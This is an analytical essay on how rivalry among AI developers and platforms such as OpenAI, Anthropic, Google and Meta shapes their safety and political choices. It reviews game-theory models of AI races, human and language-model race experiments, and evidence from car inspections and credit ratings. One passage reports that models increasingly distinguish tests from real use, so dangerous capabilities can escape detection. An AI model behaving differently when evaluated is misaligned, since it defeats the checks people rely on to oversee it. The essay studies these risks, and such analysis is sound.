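# How competition between large AI and platform companies shapes their politics and their safety decisions

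## The companies, what they compete for, and how rivalry could change their conduct

A few large companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and some of them also run the social networks, search engines and app stores through which most people use the internet. They compete for users, customers, staff, money and political favour. Many researchers, critics and company leaders think this competition affects prices and products, and also how carefully the companies test AI models, what they let people post, which laws they lobby for and how close they stay to governments. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported a warning from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that "race conditions", meaning pressure to outpace rivals, can drive reckless decisions. Such effects are plausible but hard to test, because a company under competitive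 pressure usually has other reasons for what it does.

### The companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and still loses heavily. Its operating loss for July to September 2026 was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic sells the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google, which belongs to Alphabet, has its own Gemini models and an advertising business to pay for them.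 Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and came later to frontier AI. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have opened accounts with Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in August 2026. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and its capital spending reached $45.2 billion in a single quarter, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Elon Musk's AI company xAI belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion on the stock market in June. Three other companies have narrower roles: Apple controls which apps reach an iPhone, TikTok competes with Meta and Google's YouTube for people's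 attention, and Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI models run.

OpenAI's consumer product lead, Adam Fry, supplied the figure for ChatGPT's users in the table below in an interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*.

| Company | Main AI products | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Reach or growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Codex | $10 billion | 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT | iXBT; Kantrowitz |
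| Anthropic | Claude, Claude Code | about $17 billion | revenue up about 47% on the previous quarter | iXBT |
| Alphabet (Google) | Gemini | $127.6 billion | 1 billion users of the Gemini app | IBTimes UK |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud, Copilot | $92.3 billion | Azure revenue up 48% on the previous year | ynet |
| Meta | Muse | $64.6 billion | 3.64 billion daily users across its apps | Veiga |

The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Investors who ignored the difference overestimated OpenAI's yearly revenue by about $20 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

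These companies also invest in, supply and buy from one another. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares alongside the November listing. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030. Alphabet owns a stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI, so Alphabet profits if SpaceX does well. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to the website The State of AI. A company that profits from a rival's success has less reason to undercut it, so selling similar products does not show how hard two companies compete.

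### What they compete for

ChatGPT is ahead of Gemini in the contest for users' time, but it is losing share. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini wordt door meer dan 1 miljard mensen gebruikt* reported figures from the analysis firm Similarweb showing that ChatGPT drew 55.7% of the world's web traffic to generative AI tools in October 2026. Gemini drew 24.2%, up from 13.6% a year earlier. Gemini's billion users are monthly and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion are weekly, so the gap is wider than those totals suggest. Chatbots also threaten Google's search business. Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* noted that OpenAI has not explained how it calculated this, and that an outside estimate from mid-2025 was 12%.

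Business customers pay more and switch faster. In March 2026 Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24.4% to 30.6% and OpenAI's fell from 46% to 35%, according to data from the spending-management firm Ramp cited in AI Central's *Race to a Trillion*. OpenAI then cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported both cuts. It also cited Anthropic's share prospectus, which said that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. This suggests that customers are paying for the newest models.

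The companies bid against one another for the researchers, computing power and capital they need to build new models. Pay packages for leading researchers keep growing, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* by the antitrust scholar Felstead (2026). Anthropic has committed some $900 billion to computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Commitments on that scale tie a company to continued growth, since much of the money falls due whether or not customers come. The companies have also competed to list first on the stock market. In June, Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* relayed analysts' argument that the first to list might gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not have the appetite for two such offerings at once. OpenAI has put off its listing until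 2027.

Governments are also customers, especially for defence, and they can punish companies. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses, and the company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or avoid purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

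### Five ways rivalry could change conduct

The argument rests on the economic idea of an externality, a harm or benefit of a company's choice that falls on others. A developer that skips a month of testing gains a month of sales, but strangers bear much of the harm if the model then helps someone attack a hospital's computers. That harm may exceed what the developer could pay for. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

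When there is an externality, competition can produce a race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower a standard because any company that kept it alone would lose ground. They may do this even if they would all prefer that everyone kept the standard. A safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, quoted by Felstead, said that even if one laboratory wants to act responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up", and this "pushes all to speed up". Economists have modeled this choice formally, but the informal argument is enough to identify five kinds of conduct.

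The most direct way rivalry could change a company's conduct is by leading it to cut safety work to save time. When revenue depends on models less than six months old, a delay of two or three months for testing takes up much of the period in which a model earns most. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. It also called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. This share does not show whether rivalry reduced safety work, because nobody knows what a company without rivals would have spent. Still, OpenAI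 withdrew the planned launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after deciding that it failed to meet safety standards, even though Anthropic was ahead of it in revenue at the time.

A company may also match a rival's looser rules. If one social network relaxes its content moderation (setting and enforcing rules on what users may post), a stricter network risks losing users who dislike strict rules. AI developers face the same choice over their safety policies. In early 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy so that it promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead.

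Rivalry can push companies to get people to use their products more, whether or not that is good for the user. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 model won over many users, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT first. OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. This is unusually clear evidence that a competitor's release changed what a company worked on, although faster and more reliable answers are not harmful in themselves. Two months later, ChatGPT began showing advertisements, which Altman had once described as an undesirable last resort. Companies that sell mainly to businesses also have a reason to encourage personal use. Anthropic described individual users to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel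 engine", because people who like Claude at home press for it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quoted that phrase alongside the company's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health "are not yet fully understood".

A company can use lobbying to hurt competitors without improving its own products. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, which means seeking a rule or campaign that burdens competitors more than the company itself. For example, a law that requires app stores to check users' ages puts the work on Apple and Google rather than on companies that only make apps. But when every large developer opposes the same safety bill, they are acting on a shared interest, and rivalry explains little of their opposition unless they fear competitors the bill would not cover.

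Finally, companies may court governments as customers or protectors. A government can shield a favoured company from foreign competitors, antitrust suits or unwelcome laws, and a company that refuses a government's terms risks losing business to a competitor that will accept them. When Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but its willingness to sign weakened any leverage Anthropic gained by refusing.

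### When safety pays

Competition can also work in the other direction. In a race to the top, rivals each raise a standard because customers, staff or the public reward the company that does. Anthropic has made this a strategy, and told investors it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. There is some evidence for it. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company defied the Pentagon. Staff respond as well: Anthropic exists because OpenAI researchers left over safety, and OpenAI lost its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in 2024 after he concluded that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.)

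How much buyers reward safety depends on what they can see and who would be harmed. A bank that buys an AI agent suffers if the agent leaks its data, so it will pay for security. It gains little from tests of whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. Those tests are also hard for outsiders to judge, and getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The download surge followed a public stand against a government, which any consumer could notice, so it is little evidence of demand for careful testing. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

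### Other explanations for the same conduct

Governments press companies directly, so a platform that drops its moderation rules just after an election may be responding to the new administration rather than to another platform. The Anthropic dispute shows how strong this pressure can be. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August 2026 that the government's actions were retaliatory and violated the company's free-speech rights, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. If government pressure is the main cause, companies' conduct should change when officials or their demands change, even if the market does not.

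Leaders also act on their own beliefs. Anthropic contends that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls this position the paradox at the centre of the company's pitch to investors. Someone who holds that position will build stronger models even without a close rival. Belief and competition are hard to separate as causes, because the case for building at the frontier usually includes the claim that less careful developers would be there anyway.

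A company may have changed a rule because it learned that the old one did not work. Content filters remove lawful posts by mistake, and safety policies written in 2023 relied on tests that later models can recognise. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and some revision is to be expected when honest people work with immature methods. If a company changed a rule because of what it learned, it should be able to point to the failures, and the new rule should serve the same purpose better.

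The remaining alternative is that companies misbehave because they dominate their markets, and users or customers have nowhere else to go. Meta fits this explanation better than the AI developers do. In the third quarter of 2026 it took a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with 48 states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, and still earned a net profit of $9.86 billion. High profits do not prove dominance, but they let a company absorb penalties that would ruin a smaller one. Dominance in the AI market is more disputed. The Decoder reported that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of a group of 34 AI start-ups, a figure that leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta. Felstead cites an assessment by the research institute RAND that the market for large AI models has features of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can serve most cheaply, but adds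 that others dispute the concern about concentration. The price cuts count against dominance, as does the fact that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has held the lead for long. Which explanation is right matters for policy, because breaking up a dominant company would intensify the rivalry that, according to the race-to-the-bottom argument, causes misconduct.

### Telling the explanations apart

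Four questions help to sort these causes in a particular case.

1. Did rivals move first? A company that loosens a rule before any competitor has done so is not matching anyone, though it may be acting on a move it expects.
2. What do internal documents or the company's own statements say of the motive? A memo that names a competitor and a falling market share counts for much more than a speech.
3. Did companies in a different competitive position act differently? Anthropic earns substantially all its revenue from AI, while Google and Meta can live on advertising. If the exposed company cuts a safeguard and the cushioned ones keep it, competition becomes more likely as the cause. If they all change within the same month, a common cause such as a new government deserves a closer look.
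4. Would another explanation predict the same conduct? If so, the case is weak evidence for competition even when the timing fits.

The second question needs the most care because companies often blame competition in public, and doing so benefits them. It shifts responsibility to their rivals and supports requests for favours, such as lighter regulation to keep ahead of China or permission under antitrust law to cooperate with competitors. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the developers had stalled binding rules for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". On his account, the competitive pressure is real, but the companies are partly responsible for it.

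Anthropic's conduct in September 2026 shows the difficulty. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 calling for slower progress in frontier AI. Ten days later the company released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said its call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The article also quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who suspected that warnings from people at AI companies were partly "PR and marketing" before the stock market listings, and the timing of the essay and the release is consistent with both accounts.

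A share prospectus is somewhat better evidence than an essay, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in one. But lawyers fill prospectuses with every risk they can think of, and nearly all of them mention competition. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as a statement that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can improve themselves. That may describe the market accurately, but a company that had already decided to go ahead for its own reasons would tell investors the same thing.

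## What economic models and experiments predict about competition and safety

A game between two companies can show when competition should make them careless. Suppose their market is worth 100 and each company chooses to be careful or fast. If both are careful, they get 50 each. If only one is fast, it gets a larger share, *s*, and the other gets 100 − *s*. If both are fast, they still get 50 each, because neither gains a lead. But each fast company adds a probability *p* of an accident that leaves both companies with nothing.

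If *s* = 80 and *p* = 10%, a fast company facing a careful rival has a 90% chance of keeping its 80, so it can expect 72. The careful rival can expect 90% of 20, which is 18. If both companies are fast, the chance of an accident is 20%, and each can expect 80% of 50, which is 40.

| A company's own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 18 |
| Fast | 72 | 40 |

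Each company does better by choosing speed, whatever its rival does, so both choose it. They end up with 40 each, although both could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, which means neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

The result depends on *s*, the share a fast company takes from a careful rival. Against a careful rival, a company does better by moving fast when *s*(1 − *p*) > 50, which means the risk *p* must be below 1 − 50/*s*. Against a fast rival, the condition is 50(1 − 2*p*) > (100 − *s*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to the same limit. When *s* is 80, the limit is 37.5%. When *s* is 55, it is about 9%, so both companies would be careful at a risk of 10%. If the risk of ruin is only 1%, moving fast is the better choice once *s* passes 50.5, a very slight lead.

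Changing who pays for an accident can reverse the result. Suppose an accident also did 500 worth of damage to strangers, and the law made fast companies insure against it. A fair premium would be 50, so the fast company's expected payoff would fall from 72 to 22. Customers could have the same effect if they could see which company was careful and preferred it. If they gave it more than half of the market, *s* would be below 50 and a company would never gain by being fast.

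### Racing to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

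The danger rises with the number of teams and with enmity, the paper's term for how much each team minds losing to another. Suppose that capability varies as widely as safety does, that no team knows how capable anyone is, and that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas then give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take no risk.

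More surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. If all the teams in the same example know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

### How much faster competing developers go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower usually reduces the danger because safety researchers have more time to learn how to control AI before developers reach each new level of capability.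 A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three.

When the developers compete, they spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would extend this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. The rule would be close to a pause, allowing only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. Progress would continue mainly because total computing power doubles every six months. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

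Gan attributes the difference to two forces, the contest for commercial leadership and a hazard externality. In the model, half of the industry's final value goes to a single winner, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is the same size whoever wins, so a developer that speeds up gains only what the others lose. The hazard externality arises because a developer that speeds up endangers all three companies but considers only its own loss.

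To compare the forces, Gan asks how much a further month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole period. A racing developer accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *V* is the reduction in hazard, *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, *κ* is the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers the right-hand side is 8.3%. Waiting for profits accounts for 0.25 points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule only the 0.25 remains, because moving everyone together changes nobody's chance of winning and the developers count the whole danger.

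The contest and the externality both add to the risk of catastrophe, and the share each explains depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between full speed and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the gap for the contest to explain. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share is 44%, so the externality explains more of the gap than the contest does.

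The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The exercise therefore supports only a conditional claim. If developers go this fast when the danger is this great, a strong contest could explain it, but impatience and shared danger cannot. No contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed behaviour if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, although those estimates did not assume such a fast takeoff. The common rule is also not the best one for society, because it leaves out the benefits of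 earlier AI to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies.

The model helps explain why a company may change little by slowing down alone. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three developers. The slow developer removes much of its own contribution to the danger, but the other two still compete with each other for the prize. A voluntary promise by all three to go slowly would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but does not limit how fast companies go, would not slow the race.

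Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect, because developers would use some of the added safety to race faster. If every developer had to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, their research share would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety requirement and a common limit on research, the chance would be 4%.

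Gan also finds that more competitors make the race faster and riskier. Two developers would take about 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four would finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk. This supports the worry that breaking up dominant companies could make AI development less safe, at least when the danger is a shared catastrophe. Publishing every advance immediately would slow developers to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's work would move everyone closer to the danger. Real open-source releases would slow developers less, because these releases come with delays, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

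### When companies might slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. It finds that profit-seeking rivals can sometimes restrain themselves.

In one model, two companies can each raise their AI capability at a speed of up to 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1, so it rises more slowly than the capability of a company at full speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading company passes it, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both companies' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as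 its rival's capability rises.

The companies can race, which means both go at full speed forever. They can also pace themselves, deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up. When one company is ahead and close enough to the threshold, it holds back until its rival catches up, and then both advance together with the threshold. In the simplest version, where the risk of disaster has one constant value *λ* anywhere above the threshold, three outcomes are possible:

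- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half of the companies' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At 0.9 of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to make companies hold back. Faster safety research favours pacing because a company that waits for it gives up less growth. Patience also favours pacing when the risk increases with distance above the threshold, because patient companies care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

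Competition does its damage in the middle range, where both companies would prefer to pace themselves but a company that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. The width of this range is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows with the harm that one company's progress does to the other's profits. In the lowest range, both companies are better off racing, and an agreement between them would not make them slow down.

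Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so rivals cannot see their latest progress. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between development and release. A company that secretly breaks from pacing can build a lead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half of top speed, a six-month delay lets the cheater gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. Pacing survives any delay if the risk is high enough, but in part of the range where pacing is possible, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR.

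Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but the two models give companies different options. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to take fewer. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a company that sees a rival speed up can respond, and the threat of that response discourages rivals from speeding up. The same difference explains why Gan expects voluntary promises to fail while Fudenberg and Koh think some could hold. Which model fits better depends on how quickly real companies can observe one another and react.

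Fudenberg and Koh's optimistic results also depend on companies expecting a disaster to hurt them. If an accident mainly hurt outsiders and left the developers in business, the developers would give the risk almost no weight in their decisions, and the model would predict racing. The model has only two companies, and their spending does not affect how fast safety improves.

### When rivalry increases spending on safety

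*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a different kind of harm, in which an accident hurts the company that uses the AI. It models one provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The agency can reduce such errors by collecting data and training the model further, and the provider can do the same for all its customers at once.

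Competition among the agencies generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. It counts that business as a gain even though its competitors lose it. The same kind of incentive makes Gan's developers go too fast, except that here a company gets ahead by being safer.

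If five businesses sell close substitutes, at 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that cutting one business's costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to that business as to the industry as a whole. But more competition does not always mean more safety, because it reduces each business's profits and sales. Each then has less to gain from investing, and total spending can fall.

The provider may spend too little on safety. In the main model, it bears none of the cost of accidents and benefits from a safer product only through the higher fees its business customers pay. It has to bargain over those fees, so it receives only part of the value its safety work creates. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they negotiate separately. In the model, a legal minimum for the provider's safety work would not reduce total safety spending and could raise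 it, although a very strict minimum might drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophic risks. The main model has only one provider, so it does not show how rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affects their safety spending.

| Model | Who loses from an accident | How a company gets ahead | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
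| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams | Cutting precautions | More teams and more enmity usually mean more danger |
| Gan | All developers | Arriving early | Developers go much faster than under a common rule |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both companies | Greater capability | Racing at low risk, pacing at high risk, either in between |
| Tsoy | The business using the AI | Lower costs, including fewer accidents | Businesses spend more on safety, while the provider may spend too little |

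The predictions depend mainly on who bears the harm, whether buyers can see and value safety, and how much the winner gains. A company can face all of these incentives at once, so evidence that competition improved its protection against data leaks would not show that competition had improved its tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Testing the race with people and language models

The models assume that companies work out their best choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival technology companies to see what people chose in practice. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who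 chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

The player in front at the end won 100 points but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe. Always choosing Unsafe carried the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

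The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Players with a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as players with a 60% maximum. Willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict players' choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. It differed from the other two, but the comparison is hard to use because the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to one caption, players chose Unsafe more often at the higher risks, while the regressions and the discussion indicate that they chose it less often.

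The paper's main findings come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if their rival had just done so, depending on the specification. The paper also reports that people took more risks when they were behind.

The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence for the effect of falling behind. The effect of falling behind applies when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). It does not clearly hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, which accounts for some pairs being generally less safe than others, the estimated copying effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold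 for significance.

The rules of the game may also explain part of the result. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher payments without risk. Real companies that fall behind may have a similar incentive, since they have less to lose, but the experiment cannot show whether players chose Unsafe for this reason or because they feared falling behind.

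A larger limitation is that the experiment cannot show how people would behave with less competition, because no group developed its technology alone or for a smaller prize. Only the maximum risk varied. The experiment also leaves out harm to others, since a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. It does offer some evidence that, once a race is under way, unsafe behaviour by one side encourages it in the other.

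In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rival's last move best predicted the next move of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's.

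In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano usually took more risks when it was behind, choosing the unsafe option 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks.

These results are weak evidence of how companies behave, and they may not even reflect how language models reason about a race. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Giving it a card with the payoffs already calculated raised its rate of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. The researchers did not report the full test for the other models, and they describe their findings as exploratory.

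### Evidence from car inspections and credit ratings

Better evidence on the effect of competition itself comes from markets where the number of competitors varies. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28,001,355 vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State, many of which also repair cars. The car's owner chooses the garage, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. A garage that passes a polluting car pleases the owner and may keep their repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

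Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which fits the idea that owners shop for an easy test. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, was associated with more leniency, though by less each time.

Places with many garages might have cleaner cars, so the researchers looked for a way to separate cheating from real differences. New York tests the tailpipe emissions of cars built before 1996. A mechanic can manipulate that test by temporarily adjusting the car or by testing a different one. From 2004 the state checked newer cars through their onboard computers, which makes cheating harder. Leniency rose with competition significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Cleaner cars would not readily explain that pattern, but the study did not assign competitors at random, and the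 researchers mostly describe the results as associations.

In the same study, new garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more lenient than established ones when competition was strong. Competition had less effect on garages whose customers were less likely to leave. If AI companies behave similarly, the first to loosen a safeguard will probably be a newcomer or a company whose users can easily switch.

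Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay them, and it prefers a high rating. Investors bear the cost if the rating is too generous. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the business before Fitch became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used Fitch's growth to study the effect on the two established agencies. The ratings they issued rose, but became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default. The last two changes matter most, because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer.

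The design is weaker than the comparison between older and newer cars because Fitch did not gain its market share at random. It may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's share on corporate bond ratings with controls for that problem.

Evidence on government debt ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, another competitor, gained share. DBRS seems to have used lenient ratings to win business. Stronger pressure from regulators made the agencies less inclined to inflate ratings for market share.

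## Meta's relaxation of its speech rules in January 2025

If social networks respond to competition as New York's garages did, they should loosen their speech rules when users can easily leave for a more lenient rival. On January 7, 2025, Meta relaxed the rules of Facebook, Instagram and its text-based network Threads. It already had a more lenient rival in X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought more than two years earlier and whose moderation he had loosened. But Donald Trump was also due to take office in 13 days, and he had threatened to send Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to prison.

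### What Meta changed

In a short video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated the accuracy of posts. Meta would replace it with Community Notes, a system X already used, in which users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate the notes. The decision affected contracts with 10 American organisations, according to PolitiFact. Meta kept its fact-checking arrangements in other countries.

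Meta also narrowed its ban on hateful conduct. Zuckerberg said it would drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". The new policy let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill and no longer explicitly banned referring to women as household objects.

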